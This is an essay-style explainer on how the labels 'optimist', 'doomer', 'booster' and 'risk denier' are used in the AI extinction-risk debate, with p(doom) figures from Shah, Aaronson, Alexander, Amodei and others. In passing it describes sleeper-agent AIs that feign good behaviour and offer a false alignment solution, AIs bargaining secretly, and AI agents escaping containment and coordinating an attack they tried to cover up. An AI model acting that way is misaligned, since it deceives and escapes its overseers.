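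Herbert Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau (2003) found similar evidence in schools, using data on more than 100,000 fifteen-year-olds in 26 countries. Among students with the same test results, those in higher-achieving schools thought less of their own academic ability.

If people judge their own optimism in the same way, a safety researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent and whose colleagues say 25 will tick "optimistic" on a form, while a machine-learning researcher with the same estimate whose colleagues say 5 will tick "pessimistic". A survey that used only those words would make the two fields look more alike than they are, or even reverse their order. This is an extrapolation from studies of personality and schoolwork. The effect may well be weaker for AI risk, where people can compare actual percentages, but many of them work and socialize with the same people, which should make comparison with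 colleagues hard to avoid.

### Shah, Khan and Alexander

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, about his reasons for optimism. Shah gave a 90 percent chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they came up. His estimate still left a 10 percent chance of things going wrong. Evan Hubinger caused alarm in 2026 when he gave the same figure as a lower bound.

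Hubinger and Shah were answering different questions. Hubinger was writing about everyone dying within a decade, given how he expects the world to go. Shah's figure had no deadline and assumed that nobody would make an extra effort, so his estimate of the risk with such an effort would presumably have been lower. Still, AI Impacts treated Shah as an optimist because his 90 percent was unusually high, which implies a comparison, most obviously with other people who had thought hard about AI risk. Of the cases here, this one fits the rule most easily.

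Lina Khan's optimism is harder to judge. When she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency for competition and consumer protection, an interviewer asked for her p(doom). According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, Khan answered that she was an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and she said no, more like 15 percent.

Fifteen percent would make Khan an optimist among people at the summit and a pessimist among the machine-learning researchers of 2023, but she belonged to neither group. Her answer fits the rule if she had a threshold above 15 percent in mind, and nothing she said rules that out. But we could suppose a suitable threshold whatever number she gave, so her answer doesn't support the rule. She may just have meant that she is a hopeful person. The interviewer's reaction is more informative, because someone who hears "optimist" and suggests zero is using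 the end of the scale as the threshold, as people do with "wet" and "dry". Khan's correction then told listeners how she was using the word as well as how worried she was, as Barker described.

Scott Alexander put the risk at about 33 percent in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), and headed his argument "A Case For Optimism". For comparison, he listed other people's estimates, from 2 percent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90 percent for Yudkowsky. He thought the average among people working on AI alignment was about 30 percent.

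Alexander's own figure is slightly higher than that, so if the threshold is the average among alignment researchers, he is a mild pessimist, even though he wrote the case for optimism. The rule makes him an optimist only when he is compared with a narrower group, the "some people" of his title, who were the more worried friends he had been arguing with.

Alexander is also an optimist in a more specific sense. He expects several generations of AI between today's systems and one that could kill everyone, including some as clever as the greatest scientists and at least partly cooperative. In his view, optimists and pessimists are divided over whether these intermediate systems will learn how to prevent the disaster before a system capable of causing it arrives. He thinks the systems will. A pessimist replies that some of them may be *sleeper agents*, AIs that behave well only until they get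 a chance to pursue goals nobody intended. Such an AI could give people a convincing but false solution to the alignment problem.

He then goes through six points on which the two sides differ, and is optimistic about four of them:

- AIs will probably become single-minded in pursuing a goal gradually, without a sudden jump.
- They will be able to do good alignment research before they can strike secret bargains with one another.
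- People will be able to check at least some of the solutions that AIs propose.
- Progress so far has been gradual, which gives people time to learn from weaker systems.

Alexander takes no side on how easily an AI could invent a weapon that kills everyone, and he is "not too optimistic" about how people would react to catching a few sleeper agents. Despite his hope on particular points, he still puts the chance of disaster at one in three. A reader who knew only that he had made a case for optimism would be unlikely to guess that figure.

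Alexander can also be read as an optimist without comparing him to any group. He wrote that he found it very plausible that humanity dies but more likely that it survives. On this reading, he is an optimist because he puts the chance that humanity dies at 33 percent, which is less than half. His essay fits both readings equally well.

### Aaronson's two percent

Aaronson works at the University of Texas at Austin and spent two years at OpenAI thinking about AI safety. The 2 percent figure he is known for began as the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this his "Faust parameter" in early 2023 and said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this for his estimate of the actual risk, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why it was only 2 percent.

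In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that his estimate depended on how one phrased the question. He put the chance that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2 percent. His estimate for an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century had been far above 2 percent even before AI, and AI had not lowered it. He also expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, because he expected it to be involved in everything.

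By December 2023, Aaronson was describing the figure more narrowly. In *On being wrong about AI*, he tied the 2 percent to the classic "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal such as making paperclips. He gave a much higher probability, though no number, to an existential catastrophe involving AI in some way. He was unsure what would count as a critical role for AI, and compared the question to asking whether Facebook had played a critical role in Donald Trump's election in 2016.

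He also gave a mock derivation. His rationalist friends, people from the circle around LessWrong, might regard about 50 percent as sane. His other friends might say 0.1 percent, if he could get them to consider the question at all. Aaronson took the geometric mean, which means multiplying the two numbers and taking the square root:

√(50% × 0.1%) ≈ 2.2%

The result is about 22 times the lower figure and about 1/22 of the higher one. Aaronson joked that this would make both camps sneer at him equally. An ordinary average would have been 25 percent, which would have alarmed his other friends and hardly bothered the rationalists.

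The derivation is a joke, so it is poor evidence of how he arrived at his credence. But it illustrates the rule well, because he names two groups and a typical figure for each, and his 2 percent falls between them. He is an optimist to the rationalists and a pessimist to everybody else he knows. The rationalists' view of him is more than a guess, because he wrote that some of them, who were ridiculing him on Twitter over a podcast from 2009, also disliked his figure of "merely" 2 percent. Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, also mentions many friends who are terrified of AI, few of whom put the danger below ten percent. Among them, ten percent would be close to the most hopeful answer.

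His public tone has since become much more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares' book of the same name, Aaronson said that since he had failed to see as far ahead as they did, the least he could do was update his views. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true". He recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the great open problems of mathematics. He complained that both had now happened, yet sceptics were choosing some later event as the one that would change their minds. Three weeks later, in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) urged mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to press AI companies on the pace of progress and on preventing a catastrophe for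 civilization.

Comparing a new figure from Aaronson with his old one would show how far he has moved only if he gave both in answer to the same question, either the one about the AI race or the one about paperclips. Even in 2023, he could have given a number well above 2 percent by answering the broader question about any catastrophe that involves AI. Someone who compared a narrow answer from 2023 with a broad one from 2026 would see a change of mind where there might be none, or greatly overestimate a real one.

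### Other things "optimist" can mean

The discussion so far assumes that an "optimist" is someone who assigns a low probability to catastrophe, but the word often means something else. People who argued about it on LessWrong in late 2023 suggested several other meanings.

"Optimist" can also describe a person's temperament. Ben Pace, who helps run the site, gave the example of David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, who seemed to him like an optimist about the world because he was excited about solving problems and ready to back large projects. Pace said this without knowing what probability Dalrymple gave to an AI takeover. A cheerful temperament and a low p(doom) probably go together to some extent, since expecting everyone to die is bad for a person's mood, and a gloomy person may overestimate dangers. But a person can have one without the other, and another participant thought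 that using a single word for both did harm. Cheerfulness is a good trait, and people who hear the same word used for a low p(doom) may start to feel that a low p(doom) is a good trait too, which would give them a reason to lower their estimate that has nothing to do with AI.

A person can also be an optimist about AI's benefits. Aaronson thought the AI race was about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, and perhaps more likely, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to extinction and an 80 percent chance to the end of most diseases has both high hopes and a high p(doom). A few people expect AI to replace humanity and welcome it. They count as optimists in this sense, although they think human extinction is more likely than almost anyone else does.

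Then there is optimism about averting the danger. One commenter said that he could be called an AI optimist because he thought a treaty against building superintelligence was quite achievable. A person like that may be very pessimistic about the technology itself. Suppose he gives a 20 percent chance to anyone building superintelligence and a 90 percent chance to catastrophe if they do, while an engineer who expects no treaty gives 95 and 15 percent:

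20% × 90% = 18%

95% × 15% ≈ 14%

Their totals are close, but he trusts governments and fears the machines, and the engineer's view is nearly the opposite. Others are hopeful about a particular line of research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, planned to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is and then build an AI that learns human values. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time. His optimism was about the plan, and his number isn't the chance that humanity survives, because something else could work if the plan failed.

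Finally, "optimist" can name a camp. In 2023, two machine-learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, took the name "AI optimists". They thought that AI would be fairly easy to control and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent. Belrose wrote of an "Optimist community" that was preparing replies to the arguments for pessimism.

Pace asked her to be careful about creating new tribes. He wrote that most people who had thought about advanced AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Philip Tetlock, did not see themselves as members of an optimist or a pessimist community. Another participant accused him of playing dumb, arguing that the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism were plainly pessimistic and that the new name was a reaction to that.

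Pace also denied, with less confidence, that most people in those communities were pessimistic even in their outlook. His examples included Shah at 10 percent, Alexander at 33 percent, and Paul Christiano, who had put the total risk at 10 to 20 percent but added that this was high enough to obsess over. Much of the disagreement goes away once each side states its threshold. All three are optimists if the threshold is one half, which supports Pace, but pessimists if the comparison group is machine-learning researchers at large, which supports his critic.

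Adopting the name "optimist" made Belrose and Pope's position, which many people around them rejected, easier to find and to argue with. The drawback is that the name also identifies a camp, and membership depends on more than a probability estimate. Someone who shares their estimate of 1 percent may want nothing to do with the camp, and a member whose estimate rises to 10 percent has to decide whether to leave it.

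### Thresholds that do not come from a group

One objection to the comparison-group rule is that some thresholds, most clearly a probability of one half, seem to be the same for everyone. A patient who is "optimistic that the operation will succeed" normally thinks success more likely than failure, whatever the other patients on the ward believe. The table applies the one-half threshold to the four people above, alongside the three thresholds from the example. It doesn't show which of the four is the most hopeful, because they answered different questions.

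| Person and credence | Threshold 0.5% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 30% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, 2% | Pessimist | Optimist | Optimist | Optimist |
| Rohin Shah, 10% | Pessimist | Pessimist | Optimist | Optimist |
| Lina Khan, 15% | Pessimist | Pessimist | Optimist | Optimist |
| Scott Alexander, 33% | Pessimist | Pessimist | Pessimist | Optimist |

A cutoff of one half accounts for all four cases. The comparison-group rule accounts for them only if we choose the group carefully for Alexander and invent one for Khan. The cutoff also explains why people who think humanity will probably survive are reluctant to call themselves pessimists, no matter how many of their colleagues are less worried.

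However, using one half as the dividing line gives absurd results elsewhere. Nobody would call a surgeon an optimist for putting the risk of death from removing an appendix at 33 percent, because patients expect that operation to be very safe. For a last-resort operation that kills most patients, 33 percent would be excellent news. One half is a natural threshold only when people have no normal level of risk in mind. This may be why it seems reasonable to some people who have discussed human extinction for years, but outrageous to people who compare AI with aeroplanes and medicines.

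Zero is another fixed threshold, and Khan's interviewer was not the only person to use it. Astral Codex Ten observed that the average online debate about AI risk is between someone who thinks the risk of extinction is zero and someone who thinks it is any other number. A threshold of zero puts Aaronson and Yudkowsky on the same side, although Yudkowsky's credence is more than forty times Aaronson's. It identifies people who dismiss the danger altogether, but doesn't distinguish among everyone else.

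A stricter objection compares AI with the risks that societies tolerate from other technologies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial risk, has long treated a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. Ten percent over a decade, spread evenly, is a little over 1 percent per year, or about a hundred times that limit. Even Aaronson's 2 percent, if he had meant it for a century, would be one in 5,000 per year, twice the limit. By this standard, all four people in the table believe that AI is unacceptably dangerous, including those who are calmer than their friends. The public reaction in September 2026 seems closest to this view. Axios described odds of 10 or 20 percent as chilling when taken at face value, without comparing them with what was typical for the field.

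This threshold does not depend on what AI researchers think, but it is still relative, because regulators set such limits partly by looking at dangers that people already accept, like death on the roads. People also accept more danger when they expect more in return, as Aaronson's Faust parameter illustrates, and a trade that one person accepts may be unacceptable to others. People who give the same estimate of the risk can also disagree about whether exceeding the limit is a reason to delay AI.

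One can do without a threshold entirely. Gowers, who had always worried more about climate change, multiplied the change in risk by the number of people alive. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The answer is the same whether the cut is from 30 percent to 29.9 or from 2 percent to 1.9, so the calculation doesn't require deciding who counts as an optimist.

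The objection therefore shows that "optimist" is not always relative to a group of people. It does not refute Kennedy's more general account, in which comparison with colleagues is only one of many ways the context can set a threshold. When someone inside the field calls a researcher "optimistic" about AI, the best first guess is still that the comparison is with colleagues, because people in the field know one another's estimates. When a politician or a journalist uses the word, the threshold is at least as likely to be one half, zero or the safety of aeroplanes.

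## The word "doomer"

Before people applied "doomer" to AI, they had used it about oil shortages, then about a certain kind of miserable young man, and then about the climate. Readers of an article on AI may bring those associations to the word, but most of these don't fit the people the article describes.

### From peak oil to AI

The first doomers met on internet forums in the 2000s to discuss *peak oil*, the point when world oil production would reach its maximum and start to fall. They expected the shortages to bring down industrial society, and some of them chose the name themselves. Patrick White described them in the Canadian newspaper the Globe and Mail in March 2008. Some urged people to prepare. Paul Chefurka, a self-described doomer, ran a website that advised readers to eat lower on the food chain, alter their homes for the apocalypse and consider not having children. Chris Lisle,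 a US Army Ranger who wrote advice on surviving the collapse, told fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". Other members felt only resignation.

Ten years later, the resigned kind of doomer became a cartoon character. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had been mocking various groups with versions of Wojak, a crudely drawn bald man, and giving these characters names that rhymed with "boomer", slang for someone born in the postwar baby boom. Their doomer, who first appeared in September 2018, was a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". Kaitlyn Tiffany wrote in The Atlantic in 2020 that such men no longer look for friends and take no joy in anything, because they know the world is ending.

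Climate politics brought the term to a wider audience. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe, and commentators on his essay began using the word "doomer". The sustainability professor Jem Bendell claimed in a self-published paper, *Deep Adaptation*, that civilization would soon break down whatever anyone did, and that people should prepare to live with it. Readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann called it "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and warned that its "doomist framing" would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change.

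Mann complained that climate doomers discourage people from acting, whereas critics of AI doomers usually complain that they want governments to do too much. Someone who learned the word from the climate debate will probably assume that an AI doomer has given up, when the person may be lobbying for a treaty.

By 2023 "doomer" was common in arguments about AI, where people already talked about p(doom). The word also rhymes with "boomer". In 2019 "OK boomer" had become a popular way for young people to dismiss an older person's opinion. "OK, doomer" lets a speaker dismiss a warning about AI in the same way, without explaining why the danger is small.

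### Plausible, probable or inevitable

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three beliefs that can earn a person the label:

- Extinction caused by AI is *plausible* enough to deserve attention and to justify giving something up to prevent it.
- Extinction is *highly probable*, but still worth trying to prevent.
- Extinction is *inevitable*, and trying to prevent it is a waste of effort.

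The "plausible" sense covers by far the most people. AISafety.info illustrates it with a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called in 2023 for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of the leading AI companies. Signers did not have to give a probability, and someone who put the risk at 2 percent could have signed sincerely. Evan Hubinger is a doomer in this sense. So is Rohin Shah, despite his reputation as an optimist, because he works on preventing the catastrophe.

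AISafety.info gives Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, as examples of people who think extinction is highly probable. They expect humanity to fail to prevent it but think it should try anyway. No one has set an agreed figure for "highly probable". Dan Hendrycks, who puts the chance at over 80 percent, would qualify on almost any reading, but someone at 50 percent might not. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) used the word in its headline to describe Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who said that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

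Hardly anyone prominent in the AI debate is a doomer in the sense of believing that doom is inevitable. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99 percent, still argues against building superintelligence, which would be pointless if he thought nothing could stop it. Yudkowsky came close on April Fools' Day 2022, when he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". But he measured dignity by how much people improved humanity's odds of survival, however slim, so he was in effect telling readers to keep working.

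Fatalism is more common about climate change than about AI, probably because much of the warming has already happened and billions of people contribute to it, so a person can believe that the worst can no longer be prevented. By contrast, nobody has yet built an AI that can kill everyone. Only a few companies can afford to try, and a government could in principle stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares made their prediction conditional in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

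Climate fatalists can also prepare for what they expect by moving north or learning to grow food, as Bendell's readers did, but nobody can prepare for human extinction. People who think AI will certainly kill everyone therefore have little reason to organize, write papers or answer surveys, so there may be more of them than the public debate suggests.

People are more often resigned about whether anyone can stop the race to build superintelligence. Coxon described colleagues who keep working because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. They may be fatalists about politics, but few people would call them doomers for that.

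### Looser uses

Some people also use "doomer" for views that aren't about extinction. AISafety.info mentions its use for the belief that AI will put artists out of work, and even for the belief that AI is doomed to remain weak, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's worry. Outside the AI debate, a doomer can be anyone who is gloomy about technology, like the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. This association is also misleading, because many AI doomers are enthusiastic about most other technology.

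The most common of the looser uses concerns job losses. In June 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "AI czar", responded to a warning that AI could push unemployment as high as 20 percent within a few years. He told an Amazon conference that AI can replace pieces of a job more easily than a whole one (Struyk, *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*). He may well be right, but that has no bearing on extinction, because unemployment could reach 20 percent even if AI never threatened anyone's life. In August, Fortune's *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (2025) again covered his views on jobs under the heading "doomer".

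Fortune (2026) later described the "AI doomer mindset" in a way that requires only the belief that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That description would include a person who expects AI to bring more fraud and surveillance than benefits. It would very likely also include critics who focus on AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru, although they oppose the doomers.

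### Ruby's case against the word

In 2023 one of the people who run LessWrong, writing as Ruby, argued that the word "doomer" makes people think less clearly. Many of the people it describes read the site.

Ruby's main worry was that the label turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "Given the arguments and evidence I have, I believe X" can revise that belief next week, but "I am a doomer" sounds like a fact about what kind of person they are. The label also divides people into doomers and non-doomers, and Ruby had already heard "foomer", from "foom", a nickname for AI that improves itself explosively fast. Because people tend to share the beliefs of those around them, the groups are easy to identify, and people can easily start to think that their own group is good and the other is bad.

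Ruby also objected that outsiders had chosen the word, often as an insult. People who fitted the description seemed to call themselves doomers much less often than others called them that. Ruby acknowledged that this might be only because people surrounded by like-minded friends seldom need a name for what they all believe. Groups sometimes adopt an unkind name, as some rationalists did with "rats". Ruby thought the same might happen to "doomer", which would remove the insult but leave the identity in place.

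Ruby also found the word ambiguous. Ruby had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80 percent, but a few people at a party gave several other definitions. Ruby therefore preferred plain descriptions of what a person believes, but was not confident enough to tell everyone to stop using the word.

Readers disagreed with nearly all of this. One said that people used "doomer" quite often, and frequently without meaning it as an insult, at Constellation (a shared workspace for AI safety groups in Berkeley) and Open Philanthropy (a large funder now called Coefficient Giving). Ruby replied that the post was meant for these people, because they wanted a productive discussion and had picked up the term as it spread.

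Another reader used "doomer" for a cluster of beliefs common at MIRI and on LessWrong. Expecting a bad outcome was only one of them, so a word for that alone would not have been enough. People do need names for sets of beliefs that tend to go together, but such a name works only if speakers agree on which beliefs it covers, and Ruby's poll at the party suggests that they don't.

A third reader argued that critics needed some name for the movement because it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme. Its members had called themselves the "AI safety community" until Yudkowsky campaigned to replace that name with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which never caught on. Critics were told that "AI safety" meant someone else and that "doomers" was rude. The reader chose to use "doomers" anyway, and offered to switch as soon as the movement's members agreed on a name for themselves.

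That is a good defence of having a name, but it supports this particular name less well, because a critic could also describe the position. Other readers thought the argument hardly mattered. One called "doomer" a slur meant to make an argument seem small enough to ignore. Another blamed the tribalism on social media, where people perform for their followers, and did not expect dropping one word to help.

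Ruby's point about identity is sound, but it applies to other labels too. Ben Pace raised the same objection when Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called themselves "AI optimists". The point about ambiguity has held up best, because the looser uses of "doomer" have multiplied since 2023. The defence that insiders use the word neutrally has held up worst, because most people now hear it from politicians and headline writers, even if colleagues in Berkeley still say it without malice.

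### People who accept the label and people who reject it

Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and uses the word "doomer" without embarrassment. His p(doom) is 50 percent by 2050. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he defines doom as the permanent loss of more than 99 percent of the future's value, which does not require everyone to die. He chose 50 percent partly to show how strongly he disagrees with people who say 0.01 percent, and he does not object to Vitalik Buterin's estimate of 12 percent.

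Shapira's threshold for the label is fairly low. He calls Geoffrey Hinton a "20%-plus AI doomer", and says that he himself is "totally a nuclear doomer" because he sees a 1 percent chance each year of a nuclear war that throws humanity back to the Stone Age. From 2026 to 2050 that risk compounds to

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

So he applies the word at about 20 percent for both dangers, a long way below the 80 percent that Ruby had in mind.

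Unlike the man in the cartoon, Shapira has children and saves for retirement, though he spends a little more now than he otherwise would. He sees no reason to put off having children, since the world might not end. He resents the suggestion that doomers who acted on their beliefs would turn to violence, and says they should persuade voters if they want to change policy. He also describes himself as a techno-optimist about the years before superintelligence.

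Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the label. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that it makes him very angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. His father had died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later, so he felt he understood the harm delay can do. In an Axios interview that year, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Behind the Curtain*, he complained that everyone assumes optimists and doomers are exaggerating and nobody asks what would happen if they were right.

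Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That makes him a doomer if the word means someone who thinks catastrophe is plausible, but clearly not if it means someone who thinks it is inevitable. Part of his objection is now harder to defend, because in September 2026 he joined other heads of AI companies in urging a slowdown.

His work also differs from Shapira's. Shapira is a podcaster who wants attention for a danger, and a short, memorable word helps him get it. The head of a company that sells AI to businesses and governments has good reason to avoid a word that makes him sound hostile to his own product.

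### In politics and the press

"Doomer" was a political word in Washington before Trump returned to office. In 2024, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called Paul Christiano a "leading AI doomer" who predicted a 50/50 chance of AI wiping out humanity. The article appeared as the government was preparing to hire him for its new AI Safety Institute. In Christiano's own breakdown, only the total for all irreversible damage to humanity's future, including outcomes less severe than extinction, came near 50 percent.

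In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described this as an alleged $1 billion plot. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he was still blaming it the following April, after he had left the post of AI czar and started an AI super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections.

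The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn are among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both were early investors in Anthropic. But that doesn't prove the funding caused the distrust, and companies and investors on the other side also spend heavily. The theory also fits poorly with Quinnipiac's September poll, in which more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own.

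Trump took up the cause after Coxon resigned. On 14 September 2026 he called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", named himself the "Hoax Buster", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump put AI doomerism in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He then phoned a conference in Los Angeles and promised the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the panic was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the election season.

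Other officials gave shorter dismissals. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". But he also argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the harm from AI. A CNN headline reproduced in SUGATA AI's *AI and the end of humanity?* gave an unnamed Trump official's response to the prospect of humanity's end as "OK, doomer".

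Later that month, a memo about *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, circulated in the White House. A Trump political adviser outside the government wrote it and claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline", with Amodei among the builders, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Amodei has said in interviews that he is not an effective altruist. The adviser's other complaints included veganism, abortion and concern for shrimp. Someone who accepts this picture will take "doomer" to mean a cultural enemy, largely regardless of the p(doom) of the person it describes.

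Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* applied the word to a change in the administration's position. In 2025 Vice-President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing" about AI safety, but in 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its powerful Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to 120, partly on security grounds. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, used the same phrase for Coxon's resignation. Coxon was warning about human extinction, while the officials were trying to limit who could use one model.

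Headlines sometimes use "doomer" for one side of a dispute. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who calls that nonsense. The German and Polish editions kept both English words, but other translators had to interpret them. The French edition has *alarmistes* (alarmists) and *partisans* (supporters), and the Turkish one has terms meaning "catastrophists" and "fans of speed". The Portuguese edition calls the doomers *céticos* (sceptics), which in English would more naturally describe people who doubt the danger.

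### The charge of salesmanship

Sacks and Trump accuse doomers of sabotaging the AI industry, while critics on the left often accuse doomers of advertising it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks whether the warnings from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk are hype to attract investment. Her main argument is that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was spreading across party lines.

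The argument about hype also appears outside the left. Serazio (2026) makes it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in the business magazine Fortune. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and customers and investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. A Gizmodo article about AI doomers who are "playing with fire" pointed out that Altman has signed a warning about extinction while arguing that the United States should build the technology before its rivals do.

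This explanation is most plausible for chief executives with shares to sell, although Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. It is much less plausible for Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely, or for Coxon, who told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. An executive can also sincerely believe a warning and notice that it helps the company.

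Sacks's allies and the left-wing critics both think the warnings benefit Anthropic, either by bringing in regulation that suits it or by making its models seem powerful. If either group is right, people should trust Anthropic's statements less, but that doesn't change the probability of catastrophe.

The left is also divided. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) takes the warnings seriously and calls for aggressive regulation. He relies less on what executives say than on what AI agents did over the summer, when about 1,200 of them coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and tried to cover it up.

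### "Booster", "accelerationist" and "AI risk denier"

The labels for the other side also have problems. In nineteenth-century America, a *booster* was someone who promoted a new town to attract settlers and investors. The word still suggests a person with something to sell, so calling someone a booster is much like accusing a doomer of salesmanship. The label fits Huang, whose company makes the chips, but his commercial interest does not show that he is wrong.

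"Booster" also leaves out what a person thinks of the risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as an optimist, but he said on a podcast that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He was hopeful because he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. If Pichai thinks the danger is serious enough to rally against, he is arguably a doomer in AISafety.info's "plausible" sense as well as a booster.

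"Accelerationist", like "doomer", began as a critic's word, and some of the people it was aimed at now proudly use it for themselves. The British theorist Benjamin Noys popularized "accelerationism" around 2010 as an unfriendly name for the idea that radicals should speed capitalism up instead of resisting it. White supremacists later used the word for violence meant to hasten the collapse of society. In 2022 a group of technology enthusiasts on Twitter began calling themselves "effective accelerationists", a joke at the expense of effective altruists. Marc Andreessen endorsed accelerationism by name in a 2023 manifesto.

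A reader who knows only the far-right meaning of "accelerationist" could misunderstand Andreessen as badly as a reader who knows "doomer" from climate news could misunderstand Yudkowsky. "Accelerationist" is clearer than "doomer" in one way, since it names a policy, faster development. Basu calls Trump "an AI accelerationist from the start", which fairly describes his policies but doesn't make him a member of the movement.

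The term *AI risk denier* echoes "climate denier", which suggests that the evidence is conclusive and only a fool or a liar would reject it. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature measurements. There is also strong evidence that AI agents can escape control and break into other companies' systems, and someone who disputes that is denying something real. But the probability of extinction is a judgement, and well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

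"Denier" therefore fits Trump, who calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, better than it fits Gary Marcus, an AI researcher. Marcus told Business Insider that cyberattacks and disinformation are serious risks, but that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. Calling him a denier obscures that distinction, much as calling someone a doomer obscures that they put the risk at 10 percent.

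The term "AI risk denier" was still rare in 2023. A commenter on Ruby's post imagined critics defending "doomer" by saying "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". Another commenter asked whether anyone had actually done that, and the best example anyone gave was a half-remembered meme on Twitter.

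## The same probability with different policies

People often assume that a label for how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is also tells them what policy that person supports. Someone who learns that a researcher is a doomer will probably guess that the researcher wants AI development stopped. People also infer the label from the policy. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation leads critics to accuse it of "doomerism".

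Amodei's own use of the word also combines a belief about how likely doom is, a style of thinking and a policy position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) urged readers to avoid doomerism, by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He also complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them.

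The label "optimist" also doesn't specify a policy. In one online discussion, a participant asked a self-described AI optimist whether the name meant supporting open-source AI, opposing all regulation, or accepting a pause for safety. Any of these positions would be consistent with a low p(doom). To choose a policy, a person also has to judge how much it would reduce the risk and what its drawbacks would be.

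### When delay is worth it

Suppose a government can let companies build powerful AI now or make them wait a few years. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the risk of catastrophe if companies build it now.
- *q* is the risk if they build it after the delay.
- *B* is the value of success, compared with never having the technology.
- *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, on the same scale.
- *c* is the cost of the delay, which includes the people who die of diseases that AI would have cured in the meantime.

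Building now succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and fails with probability *p*, so its expected value is

(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L)

Waiting has the same form, with *q* in place of *p* and the cost of delay taken off:

B − q(B + L) − c

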